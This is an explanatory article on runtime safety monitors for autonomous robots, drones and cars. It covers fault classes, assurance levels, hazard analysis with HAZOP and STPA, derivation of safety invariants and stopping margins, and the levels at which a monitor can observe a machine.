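# Separating a safety monitor from an autonomous controller: what to observe, how to react and which faults are covered

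## The controller, the safety monitor and why they are separated

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a warehouse robot, drone or driverless car, that senses its surroundings, chooses its next action and moves without a person steering it. The controller does the sensing, planning and commanding, and may be one program or a long chain of them. A safety monitor is a second component that checks whether certain conditions hold while the machine runs, such as whether a robot is below some speed or far enough from the nearest obstacle to stop. When a condition fails, the monitor can trigger a reaction such as braking. The monitor does not help with the task itself, but a perfect one would prevent harm even if the controller were too poor to complete the task.

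Engineers separate the safety monitor from the controller mostly because it is easier to show that the monitor is safe. There is no accepted way to show that a large, partly learned controller is safe enough for an airliner or a public road. Engineers can often show this for a small program that checks a few conditions, though it takes effort. The strength of this argument depends on what the controller contains and what can go wrong in it.

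### The layers of a controller

Robot designers commonly split a controller into three layers. *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (Masson, 2019), a doctoral thesis from Toulouse, describes them from most to least abstract. One example is a warehouse robot that has to bring a crate to a packing table.

The decisional layer computes a plan from an abstract picture of the world. For example, it decides which crate to fetch first and chooses aisle 4 because a pallet blocks aisle 3. It is not guaranteed to produce a plan within a fixed time. The executive layer turns the plan into a sequence of tasks, such as driving to the shelf, lifting the crate and driving to the table. The functional layer carries out the tasks. Many times a second, it reads the laser scanner, computes a path around a parked trolley and sets the speed of the wheels, but none of its parts has a global view. Each layer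 sends its results to the layer above, along with any errors it could not handle.

Real machines don't always keep these layers separate. Some designers merge the executive layer into one of its neighbours, and a single neural network can map camera images directly to steering commands, which leaves no layers to inspect. Even when the layers are separate, a good score for one is little evidence that the whole machine works well. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that information can change or get lost at each boundary between sensing, interpretation, planning and action.

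### Faults, errors, failures and hazards

"Fault", "error" and "failure" are interchangeable in everyday speech, but safety engineers mostly follow the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the actual or supposed cause of an error. For a monitor, a hazard is a system state that can lead to harm.

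Suppose a programmer leaves the weight of the load out of a robot's braking formula. This is a fault, and it can lie dormant for months while the robot carries light crates. When the robot picks up a heavy crate, the formula gives too short a stopping distance, which is an error. The robot then brakes too late, which is a failure. If it is moving toward a worker with too little room to stop, it is in a hazardous state, and harm depends on whether the worker steps aside.

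It makes sense to define "fault" broadly for machines in open surroundings, as any defect or adverse cause that can lead to a hazard. Seven classes of fault cover most of what a monitor's designer must consider.

| Fault class | What goes wrong | Example in the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware fault | A physical part breaks, wears out or suffers interference | A wheel sensor stops counting |
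| Timing fault or crash | A component delivers its result early, late or never | The path planner freezes while the wheels keep turning |
| Wrong output | The result arrives on time but its content is wrong | The map shows free floor where a pallet stands |
| Design error | Developers build a mistake into the hardware or software | The braking formula ignores the load |
| Performance shortfall without any defect | Every part works as built, and the result is still not good enough | The person detector misses a crouching worker |
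| Adverse situation | The surroundings differ from what the designers planned for | Oil on the floor lengthens the stopping distance |
| Error in the monitor's own specification | The monitor faithfully enforces a wrong rule, or lacks a rule | The monitor's speed limit assumes a dry floor |

These classes overlap. A design error often shows up as a wrong output, and a crash is a failure of the planner but a fault for the robot as a whole. Avižienis and colleagues classify faults much more finely, using eight criteria that would allow 256 combinations, of which they consider 31 likely. The coarser list is useful because its classes tend to require different observations. For example, a clock is enough to detect a frozen planner but can't detect a wrong map.

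Learned components have made performance shortfalls a prominent class of problem. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, note that the best image classifier on the ImageNet benchmark got about 91% of test images right, and those images resembled the ones it had trained on. Its errors on the other 9% involve no bug or broken part. Performance gets worse in adverse situations. Cityscapes, a common driving-image dataset, has no category for dogs, so a model trained only on it cannot correctly label a dog in the road. In 2016 a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping centre drove into a toddler who had fallen to the ground. Masson recounts that the robot was unable to detect the child.

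The last class is awkward because no other component catches the monitor's mistakes. Avižienis and colleagues observe that people may recognise a gap in a specification only once they see its consequences.

### Assurance levels and the case for separation

An assurance level sets how rigorously a component must be developed and checked under a standard, with more rigour required the more harm the component could cause. Civil aviation uses DAL A to DAL E (for "development" or "design assurance level"), with A the strictest. These levels govern the development process in order to control design mistakes, and separate limits apply to failure rates. Catastrophic failures, the worst class, correspond to level A and must have an average probability below one in a billion per flight hour, according to Kris Yotam's wiki page *AC 25.1309-1*, which summarises the American circular on the subject. Cars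 use ASIL A to D, with D the strictest. Slides from the Volpe Center, a US transport research centre, show that this level depends on how severe the injury could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. Industry more generally uses the safety integrity levels (SIL) of IEC 61508. Software in continuous use at SIL 3 must have a probability of dangerous failure below one in ten million per hour, as Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* explains. The scales measure different things, so a level on one does not convert neatly into a level on another.

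Testing cannot demonstrate failure rates this low. Part 7 of IEC 61508, which India adopted as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety of Electrical/Electronic/Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Systems* (2009), lists how many uses without a safety-related failure are needed to trust software on its record. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100 per use with 95% confidence takes 300 such uses, and showing 1 in 100,000 with 99.9% confidence takes 690,000. If each use fails with probability p, the chance of n clean uses is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn), which drops below 5% only when n reaches about 3/p. For a rate of one in a billion per hour, n is three billion hours, which would take a thousand machines running day and night some 340 years without a safety-related failure. The record also counts only while the specification stays unchanged. A regularly retrained controller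 would struggle to meet that condition, because its training data is the nearest thing it has to a specification.

Aviation engineers normally assure software by writing requirements, tracing each one to lines of code and testing until every part of the code has run. This process fits neural networks badly, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. A network's intended behaviour emerges from examples, and nobody can trace a requirement to an individual numerical weight. Test coverage is also uninformative, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree and one test case can produce 100% coverage. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, found no broadly accepted way to determine failure rates for learned components and no agreed way to demonstrate their assurance.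 In 2026, Zheng and colleagues still describe severe problems of scale and specification when engineers apply formal verification (mathematical proof about a program's behaviour) directly to large models.

A monitor escapes much of this because its question is easier. Choosing a good route through a busy warehouse is hard; comparing the distance to the nearest obstacle with the braking distance is one subtraction. Engineers can review all of a program like that, and sometimes prove it correct. Masson cites a team that used the theorem prover Isabelle to verify an algorithm for avoiding static obstacles and obtained SIL 3 certification for it. (Static obstacles only, which is a real restriction in a building full of people.)

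The strictest assurance level therefore goes to the monitor. For the active-monitor design, in which the monitor can disconnect the controller's output, Fenn and colleagues describe a typical allocation of DAL A to the simple monitor and something like DAL C to the complex function. They add that this arrangement treats loss of the function as the lesser concern, which is reasonable for a robot that can stop in place but much less so for an aircraft.

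Regulators have not accepted the bargain unconditionally for learned components. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will at first exclude them from items at the two strictest levels, and that a learned component does not qualify for a lower level merely because it is part of a larger system. A designer who wants DAL C for a neural network presumably has to justify it from the architecture. The American regulator prefers to start with cases such as a network that suggests cruising altitudes to the pilot, at DAL D. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, and a joint process standard from the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE is still in development, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work.

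Separation also lets the maker retrain or replace the controller without repeating the safety argument, provided that argument rests on the monitor alone. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) sets out when this holds. The controller must have no path to the actuators that bypasses the monitor, the fallback must have its own safety case, and the monitor must bound the risk that the whole set of actions it would allow contains anything unsafe. Checking each proposal separately is not enough. Suppose a monitor wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe actions, and a controller keeps proposing unsafe actions until one passes. If the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that an unsafe action gets through within k attempts is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 40% for ten attempts and 92% for fifty. This can happen without malice, because many planners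 routinely retry after a rejection.

The case for separation also depends on the monitor staying simple. Fenn and colleagues warn that checking an output's range may not show whether the output is safe in context, and that richer checks make the monitor itself harder to verify. Ferreira and colleagues describe the same difficulty in perception. A laser can measure the distance to an obstacle, but only a learned model can pick out pedestrians in a camera image. Separation therefore works best for hazards that can be detected from a few trustworthy measurements.

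### Built-in and independent monitors

A designer can put a monitor inside one layer of the controller or apart from all of them. Built-in monitors in the functional layer typically catch sensor defects and missed deadlines. In the executive layer, a monitor can reject an erroneous request or interrupt a task, and in the decisional layer it can test a plan against safety constraints before it is executed. Masson considers built-in monitors the more powerful kind for detection and recovery. They can use the controller's own data, and they can often repair a problem where an outside monitor could only stop the machine. But they are exposed to the controller's faults. A check that runs on the planner's computer stops when that computer crashes, and a check that uses the planner's map is affected by errors in the map. Scattering checks across the layers also leaves no single component to deal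 with the safety of the machine as a whole.

An independent monitor has its own means of observing the machine and intervening, though both are usually limited. One tour-guide robot in Masson's survey worked for five months with, among other protections, a monitor on separate hardware. This monitor could observe and do little, but no fault in the main software could affect it. An independent monitor is a last barrier because it still works when everything else has failed. Some monitors are only partly independent. Another robot in the survey had a separate monitor that could filter commands or stop the machine, but it shared the controller's view of the world and potentially the controller's errors. This made the robot vulnerable to common-cause failure, where one cause disables both the controller and the monitor.

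A system can use both. Masson describes a scheme with a soft stop inside the controller and a reliable hard stop as a backup in case the soft stop does not bring the machine to a safe state, perhaps because the controller itself has failed.

Monitors also differ in whether they act. A reporting monitor compares the machine's behaviour with a stated property and issues a verdict. It can have almost no side effects. One team attached such a monitor to an autonomous research vehicle by listening to messages on its communication buses, which avoided adding code to the controller that could have disturbed its timing or invalidated an earlier certification. A report may be enough for finding bugs in development, or for hazards that build up slowly enough for a person to respond, but it comes too late for a robot half a second from a collision. An acting monitor can still stop the robot, typically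 through rules such as "if the platform goes too fast, brake". Its mistakes also affect how the machine moves, which is another reason to hold it to a high assurance level. An intermediate kind of monitor marks an output as invalid and leaves the response to downstream components. Fault coverage, the probability that a monitor both detects a harmful fault and prevents the harm, makes sense only for a monitor whose verdict leads to some reaction.

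### Where the idea and its names came from

The practice of separating protection from control is older than robots. For years, refineries and other process plants used computers extensively but did not trust them with safety. They relied instead on mechanical devices such as relief valves and on trip systems built from electrical relays (Brazendale, 1995).

*Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems* (Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher, 1987) describes an early software example, a safety module for the Austrian electronic railway interlocking Elektra. An interlocking keeps signals and points from sending trains onto conflicting routes. The prototype module was to hold roughly 100 to 200 safety assertions as if-then rules, written in a programming language made for the AI of the time. The module used AI to do the checking, whereas today AI is usually the part of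 the system that needs to be checked.

IEC 61508 describes the technique under the name "safety bag" and credits a 1986 conference paper on improving software safety with AI techniques. It defines a safety bag as an external monitor on an independent computer, built to a different specification, that ensures only that the main computer's actions are safe, "not necessarily correct". Robotics researchers later arrived at much the same component under other names, including safety manager, guardian agent, autonomous safety system, safety kernel and emergency layer. Aerospace engineers more often use the term "runtime assurance", which usually implies a verified backup as well as a check. *Diverse Monitor Techniques in Functional Safety*, by the consultancy Risknowlogy, defines a "diverse monitor" that also has a separate specification but, unlike a safety bag, runs on the same computer as the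 controller.

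## Turning hazards into conditions a monitor can check

Engineers usually start by describing hazards loosely, such as "the robot might hit someone", which a monitor can't evaluate. A monitor needs a safety invariant, a condition on observable quantities that must always hold and whose violation represents the hazard. For example, "the robot's speed stays below 2 m/s" is a safety invariant if the monitor can measure speed, but "the robot moves carefully around people" is never one because "carefully" doesn't specify anything observable.

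The wording of a hazard affects how many faults the invariant covers. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) recommends describing a state of the whole system and leaving out the causes. A robot moving with too little room to stop is in the same hazardous state whether its brakes failed, the planner froze or the map was wrong, so one invariant can cover all three. The handbook also advises against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, since it defines nothing, and suggests grouping hazards once there are more than about seven to ten. The analyst then inverts each hazard, so "aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes "aircraft must satisfy minimum separation". This step is trivial, and most of the effort goes into finding the hazards and replacing phrases like "minimum separation" with a number.

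### Two ways to search for hazards

HAZOP (hazard and operability study) dates from the 1970s and is common in the process industries. Analysts combine each parameter of a process with guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse", and ask what would happen. For example, "reverse" and "flow" together describe a product running backwards through a pipe. Robots have no such obvious list of parameters, so Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, takes them from diagrams in UML, a standard graphical notation for describing systems. Use-case diagrams show what people use the robot for, and a short accompanying text lists the conditions that must hold before, during and after each use. Sequence diagrams show the order of messages and physical contacts between person and robot, and state machines show the robot's operating modes.

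One of Guiochet's robots is a motorised walker that helps frail patients stand up. Before it starts lifting, its battery must hold enough charge to raise the patient and seat them again. Applying the guide word "no" to this condition gives a deviation in which the robot starts the lift on a low battery, stops partway and lets the patient fall. Applying "other than" gives one in which the battery is charged but the robot does not start, which confuses the patient but injures nobody. The analyst records each deviation's effect, severity and possible causes, along with a recommendation (here, to work out the worst-case power consumption beforehand). Standing up has nine conditions, and six guide words apply to each, so this use alone produces 54 combinations.

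HAZOP-UML took less than half a person-month on each of three robot projects. On the walker, it found every hazard that an expert workshop had found with a simpler method, plus new ones, such as that the robot could get in the way of medical staff during an emergency. The laboratory that developed HAZOP-UML made this comparison on one robot, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) starts from commands. The analyst draws a diagram of what controls what and what feedback each controller receives, then considers four ways a command could lead to a hazard. A warehouse robot's brake command could be missing when a worker stands in the way, come when it shouldn't and throw a tall load onto someone, come too late, or end too soon and let the robot roll down a ramp. All four can happen without a broken part. The STPA Handbook's example is an aircraft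 whose automatic brakes engage during a normal takeoff.

STPA is deliberately a worst-case method, so an analyst may not dismiss an unsafe command on the grounds that a safeguard would catch it. This rule helps when designing a monitor, because people are tempted to rely on the monitor before anyone has specified it.

STPA has some experimental support. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), participants who used it scored 12% higher on effectiveness than those who listed the failure modes of each part, but took 22 minutes longer. They scored 21% higher than those who drew fault trees, but took 28 minutes longer. The experiment did not include HAZOP, so it doesn't show whether a monitor's designer should prefer STPA or HAZOP. In Guiochet's view, STPA concentrates on chains of cause and effect and does not model scenarios of use, whereas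 HAZOP-UML models the scenarios and looks only for the hazards.

Designers can also use both kinds of method. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, combined STPA with a method related to HAZOP for computer-based systems to analyze a two-armed robot that supports patients during breast X-rays. Many of the hazards they found came from mismatched timing, premature actions and misreadings of the system's state, and a list of component failures would probably have missed them.

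*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) recommends another table for machines that make their own decisions. For each option open to the machine, the table compares the real state of the surroundings with the state the machine has registered. The obvious danger is that a robot drives into an object it has not registered. But a car that stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who isn't there may be hit from behind, so stopping can't be assumed to be safe.

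### From 1,623 deviations to four invariants

The French company Sterela is developing a robot that measures the brightness of airport runway lights. The International Civil Aviation Organization recommends doing this monthly. People currently do it after midnight, and the work is hard on their eyes. The robot is a four-wheeled platform with a light sensor on an arm at its side. The arm passes 15 to 20 cm above the lamps at up to 1.4 m/s. An operator supervises from the end of the runway but cannot see the robot.

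In the HAZOP-UML analysis that Masson reports, the diagrams contained 24 conditions and 47 messages, which led to 1,623 deviations. Of these, 226 had a meaningful interpretation and 97 had a severity above zero. Many of the 97 involved the same few dangers, and the final list had ten hazards. In one deviation, the operator loads the wrong map, which could send the robot through a prohibited zone. The recommendation was to mark the zones physically, so that the robot can detect them even with a wrong map, and to monitor the distance to them.

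The monitor handles a hazard only if it has, or could be given, the means to detect the hazard in advance and intervene in time. Six of the ten hazards did not meet this condition. Operating rules address five of them, including an open runway, an absent operator and a low battery, and the robot's mechanical structure addresses the sixth, debris falling onto the runway. The remaining four became invariants.

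| Hazard for the monitor | Invariant | What the monitor observes |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous velocity | The robot does not exceed its limits on linear and turning speed | Speed |
| No way to clear the runway for an emergency landing | The operator knows the robot's location at all times | Time since communication was lost; whether the robot is moving |
| Movement in an unauthorised zone | The robot does not enter a prohibited zone | Distance to the zone |
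| Collision with an obstacle, including a lamp | The robot does not collide with an obstacle | Position and height of obstacles; whether the robot is moving |

An earlier analysis of a factory robot from the German company Kuka produced 13 invariants, and a monitor could handle seven of them, so four out of ten is not unusually low.

The runway hazard took the most rewriting. The robot was originally meant to drive itself off the runway if a plane had to land. To rely on that, Sterela would have had to assure the navigation, battery, sensors and motors to a high standard, and the robot can't measure its battery charge precisely. Masson proposed that the operator fetch the robot instead, which works only if the operator knows where it is. If the transmitted location is always correct, the operator can lose track of the robot only if the link breaks. The invariant therefore became "the robot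 must not move if the communication is not operational", which a monitor can check with a timer and a speed reading.

The simplification depends on that assumption about the location. If positioning fails while the link still works, the invariant holds but the hazard is still present. Masson notes that this kind of rewriting has no established method and relies on the analyst's expertise. Software can derive a monitor's rules from invariants, but it takes the invariants as given.

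### Safe, warning and catastrophic states

An invariant splits the machine's possible states into those where it holds and those where it doesn't. Masson calls the states that violate it catastrophic and treats them as irreversible. This is pessimistic for an invariant such as a speed limit, since a speeding robot can slow down again, but it means the designer must prevent violations rather than repair them.

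The states where the invariant holds divide further into safe and warning states. From a warning state, the machine could reach a catastrophic state in a single step. With a speed limit v_max, the robot is in a safe state below v_max minus some margin, in a warning state between that threshold and v_max, and in a catastrophic state at v_max or above. The monitor must brake as soon as the robot enters the warning state, because by the next step the speed might already be just under v_max, where the brakes could no longer act in time.

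The monitor intervenes only in warning states, so every path from a safe state to a catastrophic one must cross a warning state. Otherwise, the monitor would not react until after the violation. The warning region must also be wide enough for the reaction to take effect before the machine reaches a catastrophic state.

A heavy platform can't gain half a metre per second in an instant, so its speed must pass through the warning range before it becomes hazardous. For obstacles, a similar gradual approach is only an assumption. Masson's collision model includes a constraint that an obstacle can't appear right beside the robot if the surrounding zones were all empty a step earlier. That is plausible on an open runway at night, but in a warehouse a worker can step out from behind a shelf, and the measured distance can drop from six metres to one between two scans. No threshold can fix this, so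 the designer has to slow the robot near blind corners or find a sensor that can detect obstacles beyond them.

### The warehouse robot's margin

The warehouse robot shares its floor with people on foot. Its speed v is 2 m/s and its brakes give a deceleration a of 2 m/s². The monitor takes t = 0.3 s to detect a problem and get the brakes working, and its distance reading can be wrong by e = 0.1 m. The invariant is that the robot must not touch a person or object while it is moving. (The Sterela model likewise treats contact with a stationary robot as harmless.)

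For an obstacle that stays still, the robot needs this much room:

vt + v²/2a + e = 0.6 + 1.0 + 0.1 = 1.7 m

The first term is the distance it covers before the brakes act, the second is the braking distance, and the third allows for the sensor.

The robot takes 0.3 s to react and v/a = 1 s to brake, so a person walking towards it has 1.3 s to get closer. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a page by a maker of safety equipment, gives the standard's walking speed as 1.6 m/s. At that speed the person covers 2.08 m, which increases the margin to 3.78 m. Sterela assumed pedestrians walk at about 5 km/h, or 1.4 m/s, which would shorten the warehouse margin by 27 cm.

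The table shows how the result changes when one value changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Margin for a still obstacle | Margin for an approaching person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 m | 3.78 m |
| Reaction time doubles to 0.6 s | 2.30 m | 4.86 m |
| Deceleration halves to 1 m/s² | 2.70 m | 6.38 m |
| Robot's speed halves to 1 m/s | 0.65 m | 1.93 m |

Doubling the reaction time adds 1.08 m to the margin, because the robot and the person approach each other at 3.6 m/s for an extra 0.3 s. Each additional tenth of a second of delay in the sensor, the computer or the brake valve adds 36 cm. Halving the speed cuts the margin roughly in half, so a monitor that computes the threshold from the current speed can let a slow robot work much closer to people than one with a fixed threshold of 3.78 m.

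### How the step goes wrong

A correctly calculated margin does not protect against a hazard that nobody listed. Guiochet says that no single technique finds all hazards, and that the diagrams in HAZOP-UML do not state environmental conditions such as the level of light. An analyst applying guide words to "drive to the shelf" will consider a robot that stops late, but may never consider oil on the floor unless someone has written the state of the floor into a condition. Hazard coverage, the share of identified hazards for which the monitor has a workable rule, does not reveal such omissions because missed hazards are not in the total.

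Completeness is also hard to test. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests comparing the causes an analysis identified with the hazards reported over a system's lifetime, but notes that such studies are difficult in practice. Hawkins and colleagues recommend an independent review or simulation of the operating scenarios. The volume of an analysis can also hide gaps. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes using language models for the repetitive parts, which may make the work more consistent but seems less likely to help when the system model itself is incomplete.

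In other cases the analyst finds the hazard, but no available sensor can evaluate the condition. Sterela's robot originally had two laser scanners low on the platform, which could not distinguish a 20 cm lamp from a standing person. The arm has to pass over lamps but must never hit people. With those scanners alone, the only safe condition would have been to keep the arm away from every object, and the robot could not have measured any lamps. The solution was to add a third laser on the arm. If a low scanner detects an object and the arm's laser doesn't, the object is low. The warehouse robot has a similar problem because a distance reading is the same for a shelf and a worker. If it kept 3.78 m from everything, it could never enter an aisle. Conditions that depend on recognising objects in camera images are even harder to check.

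The margin is wrong if the designer calculates it from typical values. Masson calls for a worst-case analysis of the machine's dynamics and of the monitor's detection and reaction time. If 2 m/s² is the median deceleration in a series of test stops, half of the stops need more than the one metre allotted to braking. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a wet floor, on which the wheels slip and the robot hits an obstacle faster than expected. If water halved the warehouse robot's deceleration and the sensor error were at its maximum, a monitor with the 1.7 m threshold would brake as designed, but the robot would still hit a stationary obstacle at 1.4 m/s, 70% of its original speed. A heavy crate or worn brakes could have the same effect.

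The person's speed is also an assumption. The previous edition of the standard does not cover running, jumping or falling, according to CSA Group's catalogue page *ISO 13855:2010* (2010). A worker running at 3 m/s would cover 3.9 m while the robot stops, which raises the margin to 5.6 m. The current edition adds a calculation for mobile machines when the direction of a person's approach is unknown, according to BSI's *BS EN ISO 13855:2024* (2024). For a comparable rule about the distance between cars, Hawkins and colleagues require developers to validate their assumptions about braking and road friction and document them in the safety case. For the warehouse robot, this means measuring stops with the heaviest permitted load on the most slippery floor it may use, and keeping it off any floor more slippery than that.

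## Choosing what the monitor observes

A safety invariant rarely determines which part of the machine the monitor should observe. For example, the warehouse robot must not touch anyone while it is moving. Its monitor could measure the distance to the nearest person. It could also check that the planner is still running, that the laser readings make sense, or that the planned path avoids aisles where people are working. These observations reveal different faults, and some give several seconds' more warning than others.

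Whatever a monitor observes, different real states can produce the same observation. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) lists this among the known uncertainties of monitoring. If a safe state and a hazardous one produce the same observation, no rule can separate them until the designer adds an observation that differs between them, as Sterela did with its third laser.

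### Six observation levels

The most basic level is hardware and timing, where the monitor checks only that components are running and on time. The usual tool is a watchdog, a timer that raises an alarm unless a component keeps resetting it. If the warehouse robot's planner resets its timer every 50 ms and the alarm comes 150 ms after the last reset, the robot travels at most 30 cm before the monitor detects a frozen planner. *Enhancing Fault Tolerance of Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Crestani, Godary-Dejean and Lapierre, 2015) mentions such timers in a museum-guide robot and a football-playing robot. A watchdog doesn't check what the planner computes, so it can't detect a planner that delivers bad paths on time. It can even miss a freeze if a separate background process keeps resetting the timer after the planning loop has hung.

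Timing also matters because a system can miss deadlines without crashing. *Multilayer monitoring for real-time applications* notes that deadlines are difficult to validate in advance on multicore and distributed computers, because many situations can cause delays or interference. It proposes monitoring deadlines at runtime instead, and demonstrates this on a driving-assistance application.

A monitor can check that sensor readings arrive at the right rate, stay within a plausible range and agree with each other. For example, it can add up acceleration readings over one second and compare the result with the change in velocity (Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*). If a wheel sensor sticks at zero while the robot speeds up, the two values disagree, often before the robot has done anything dangerous. If two sensors disagree, the monitor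 can't tell which one is wrong, so it needs a third sensor or a cautious response. Masson describes a safety kernel that widens the robot's safety distances when its distance sensor is faulty. Sensor checks miss errors that arise later in processing, such as a controller misinterpreting a good image, and they may miss dust that affects both sensors in the same way. Crestani and colleagues complain that developers usually bury these checks in the code, which leaves nobody with an overall view of them.

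Plans and commands can give earlier warning of a bad decision because the machine hasn't acted on them yet. If the planner commits to a path five seconds ahead and the end of that path enters a prohibited zone, the monitor has five seconds to respond, whether the cause was a design error or a corrupted value. But the wheels may not follow the plan, and a monitor that checks the path against the controller's own map will accept a route through a pallet missing from that map. A single neural network that steers directly from camera images produces no plan to check, so the monitor has only the short time between the command and the motion.

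The machine's measured state includes its speed, position, tilt and deceleration. A speed check detects a robot that is going too fast, whether the cause is the planner, a motor or a slope. Comparing commands with their effects can expose other faults. If the warehouse robot brakes and slows at 1 m/s² instead of 2 m/s², something is wrong with the brakes or the floor, and the monitor can detect this without a sensor for oil. These checks give little warning, however. A robot that can accelerate at 1 m/s² can gain 0.3 m/s during the 0.3 s its monitor needs to react, so the threshold must be at least 0.3 m/s below the speed limit. The robot's own state also doesn't show whether people are nearby, so the monitor can't use it alone to tell whether 2 m/s is dangerous or, as in an empty hall, harmless.

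The monitor needs its own sensors to detect people and obstacles independently of the controller. A laser scanner that measures the distance ahead covers a frozen planner, a wrong map and a person detector that missed someone. Its warning time depends on its range and the closing speed. If the range is 8 m and the robot and a person walking towards it approach each other at 3.6 m/s, the monitor has about 1.2 s before they reach the 3.78 m stopping margin. The scanner can't detect a worker behind a shelf, and it may miss glass or a load that hangs above its beam.

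Mission and operating limits define which tasks the machine should do, where, and under what conditions. A common check is a geofence, a virtual boundary that the machine must not cross. Other checks cover wind, light, battery charge and closed areas. These checks reveal faults that leave every component working normally, such as an operator loading the wrong map, and they can warn minutes ahead. However, someone has to supply the limits and keep them up to date, and the checks don't detect obstacles inside the permitted area, such as a pallet.

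Schirmer and colleagues explain why this level matters using the example of a drone that fails and falls about once in a thousand hours. The drone isn't safe by certification standards, but flying it may still be safe if it stays over unpopulated land. The safety argument then depends on the drone staying within the boundary of that area, so the monitor has to check that it does.

Observing close to the origin of a fault tends to give early warning and identify the cause, but it covers few faults. Many more causes can be covered by observing close to the harm, though this leaves less time to react. This trade-off applies to all the levels except mission and operation limits.

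### An emergency brake with monitors at several levels

*STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2022) explores this trade-off in a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. The brake controller receives the distance and relative velocity of the most important object ahead, estimated from radar and camera data. It brakes in three stages of increasing force and sends a status signal to the speed controller, which should release the throttle whenever the status is not zero.

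The researchers used STPA to work out how braking could go wrong, then derived checks for three kinds of monitor. Data monitors observe signals from sensors, actuators and controllers. Network monitors check the messages between components for delays and errors. Functional monitors check whether a component responds correctly to its inputs.

In one simulation, the researchers injected a fault into the status signal. The car braked, but the speed controller received no sign of it and kept the throttle on. After four seconds the gap to the object had shrunk to 1.9 m, when it should have been at least 2.4 m. A functional monitor at the brake controller detected the fault well before that, because it checked that strong deceleration came with a non-zero status. The functional monitor at the speed controller and the network monitor detected nothing, because the speed controller was responding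 correctly to the status it received and the network was behaving normally.

In the other simulation, a malicious device sent extra messages over the car's internal network and delayed the distance and velocity data. The network monitor detected this first. The functional monitor at the brake controller raised an alarm much later, because the car was not slowing down even though the time to collision was shorter than the time needed to stop.

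One fault was detectable in only one of the places compared, and the other spread until a second monitor caught it. Both results support monitoring at several levels, but they come from only two scenarios in a simplified model. The faults and the checks also came from the same hazard analysis, which makes detection more likely than it would be for an unforeseen fault. The researchers did not measure false alarms or test whether a reaction would have prevented a collision. A single monitor measuring the gap with its own sensor would presumably also have caught both faults, but later.

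*HALO* (2025), a safety architecture for driverless racing cars, applies similar reasoning to a whole vehicle. Bad sensor data can cause a perception failure, which can cause unsafe driving, so the architecture has monitors at every level from single software components to the complete car. It assumes that all the monitors work correctly, which the paper lists as one of its limitations. That assumption is harder to defend with more monitors, and false alarms also add up. If twenty monitors each stop a robot needlessly once every 500 hours, and their errors are independent, the robot will stop needlessly about once every 25 hours.

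### Published hierarchies

Schirmer and colleagues, who work on uncrewed aircraft, sort the properties a monitor can check into five levels. The lower three, item, system and aircraft, follow the divisions used in aviation standards. The researchers added the upper two, mission and operation, for autonomous flight. The last column of the table compares these levels with the control layers Masson uses to sort monitors.

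| Level | What the monitor checks | Example property | Closest control layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | A single element | The lidar (laser scanner) produces a value every second | Functional |
| System | Several related elements | Lidar and camera data reach the perception module at most 100 ms apart | Functional |
| Aircraft | Outputs of several systems | After a command to climb, the altimeter shows a climb within one second | Executive |
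| Mission | Whether the mission is on course and still feasible | The aircraft reaches waypoint A before B, and B before its destination G | Decisional |
| Operation | The limits within which any mission must stay | If an emergency helicopter enters the airspace, the aircraft triggers a safe landing within 30 s | None |

The control layers match the hierarchy only loosely because they describe where engineers attach the monitor, while the hierarchy describes what a property is about. An independent monitor belongs to no control layer but can check properties at all five levels if it has the data. A monitor attached only to the planner may have no information about the airspace. Sorting monitors by control layer alone therefore makes it easy to overlook the operation level.

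Engineers can write such properties in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen over time. Schirmer and colleagues quote a flight rule for an experimental NASA aircraft:

□((cmd = takeoff) → ♢[0,40] (alt ≥ 600))

The box means "always", the arrow means "if … then", and the diamond with its brackets means "at some point in the next 0 to 40 seconds". Whenever the aircraft receives a takeoff command, it must therefore reach an altitude of 600 feet within 40 seconds. Without the time limit, the rule would require only that the aircraft reach 600 feet eventually, and no flight record could show a violation because the climb might still come later. The limit also determines when the alarm comes. If the aircraft never leaves the ground, the rule is not violated until the 40 seconds are over. A one-second limit on the warehouse robot's response to a brake command would let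 it travel two metres before the alarm.

The choice of property also affects how much memory the monitor needs. A monitor can update an average over a time window with a fixed amount of memory, but for a median it has to store every value it receives in that window. If it starts a separate timer for each new waypoint, its memory use grows with the number of waypoints, which nobody knows in advance. For a component that must meet the strictest assurance level, it makes sense to prefer the average and to cap the number of timers.

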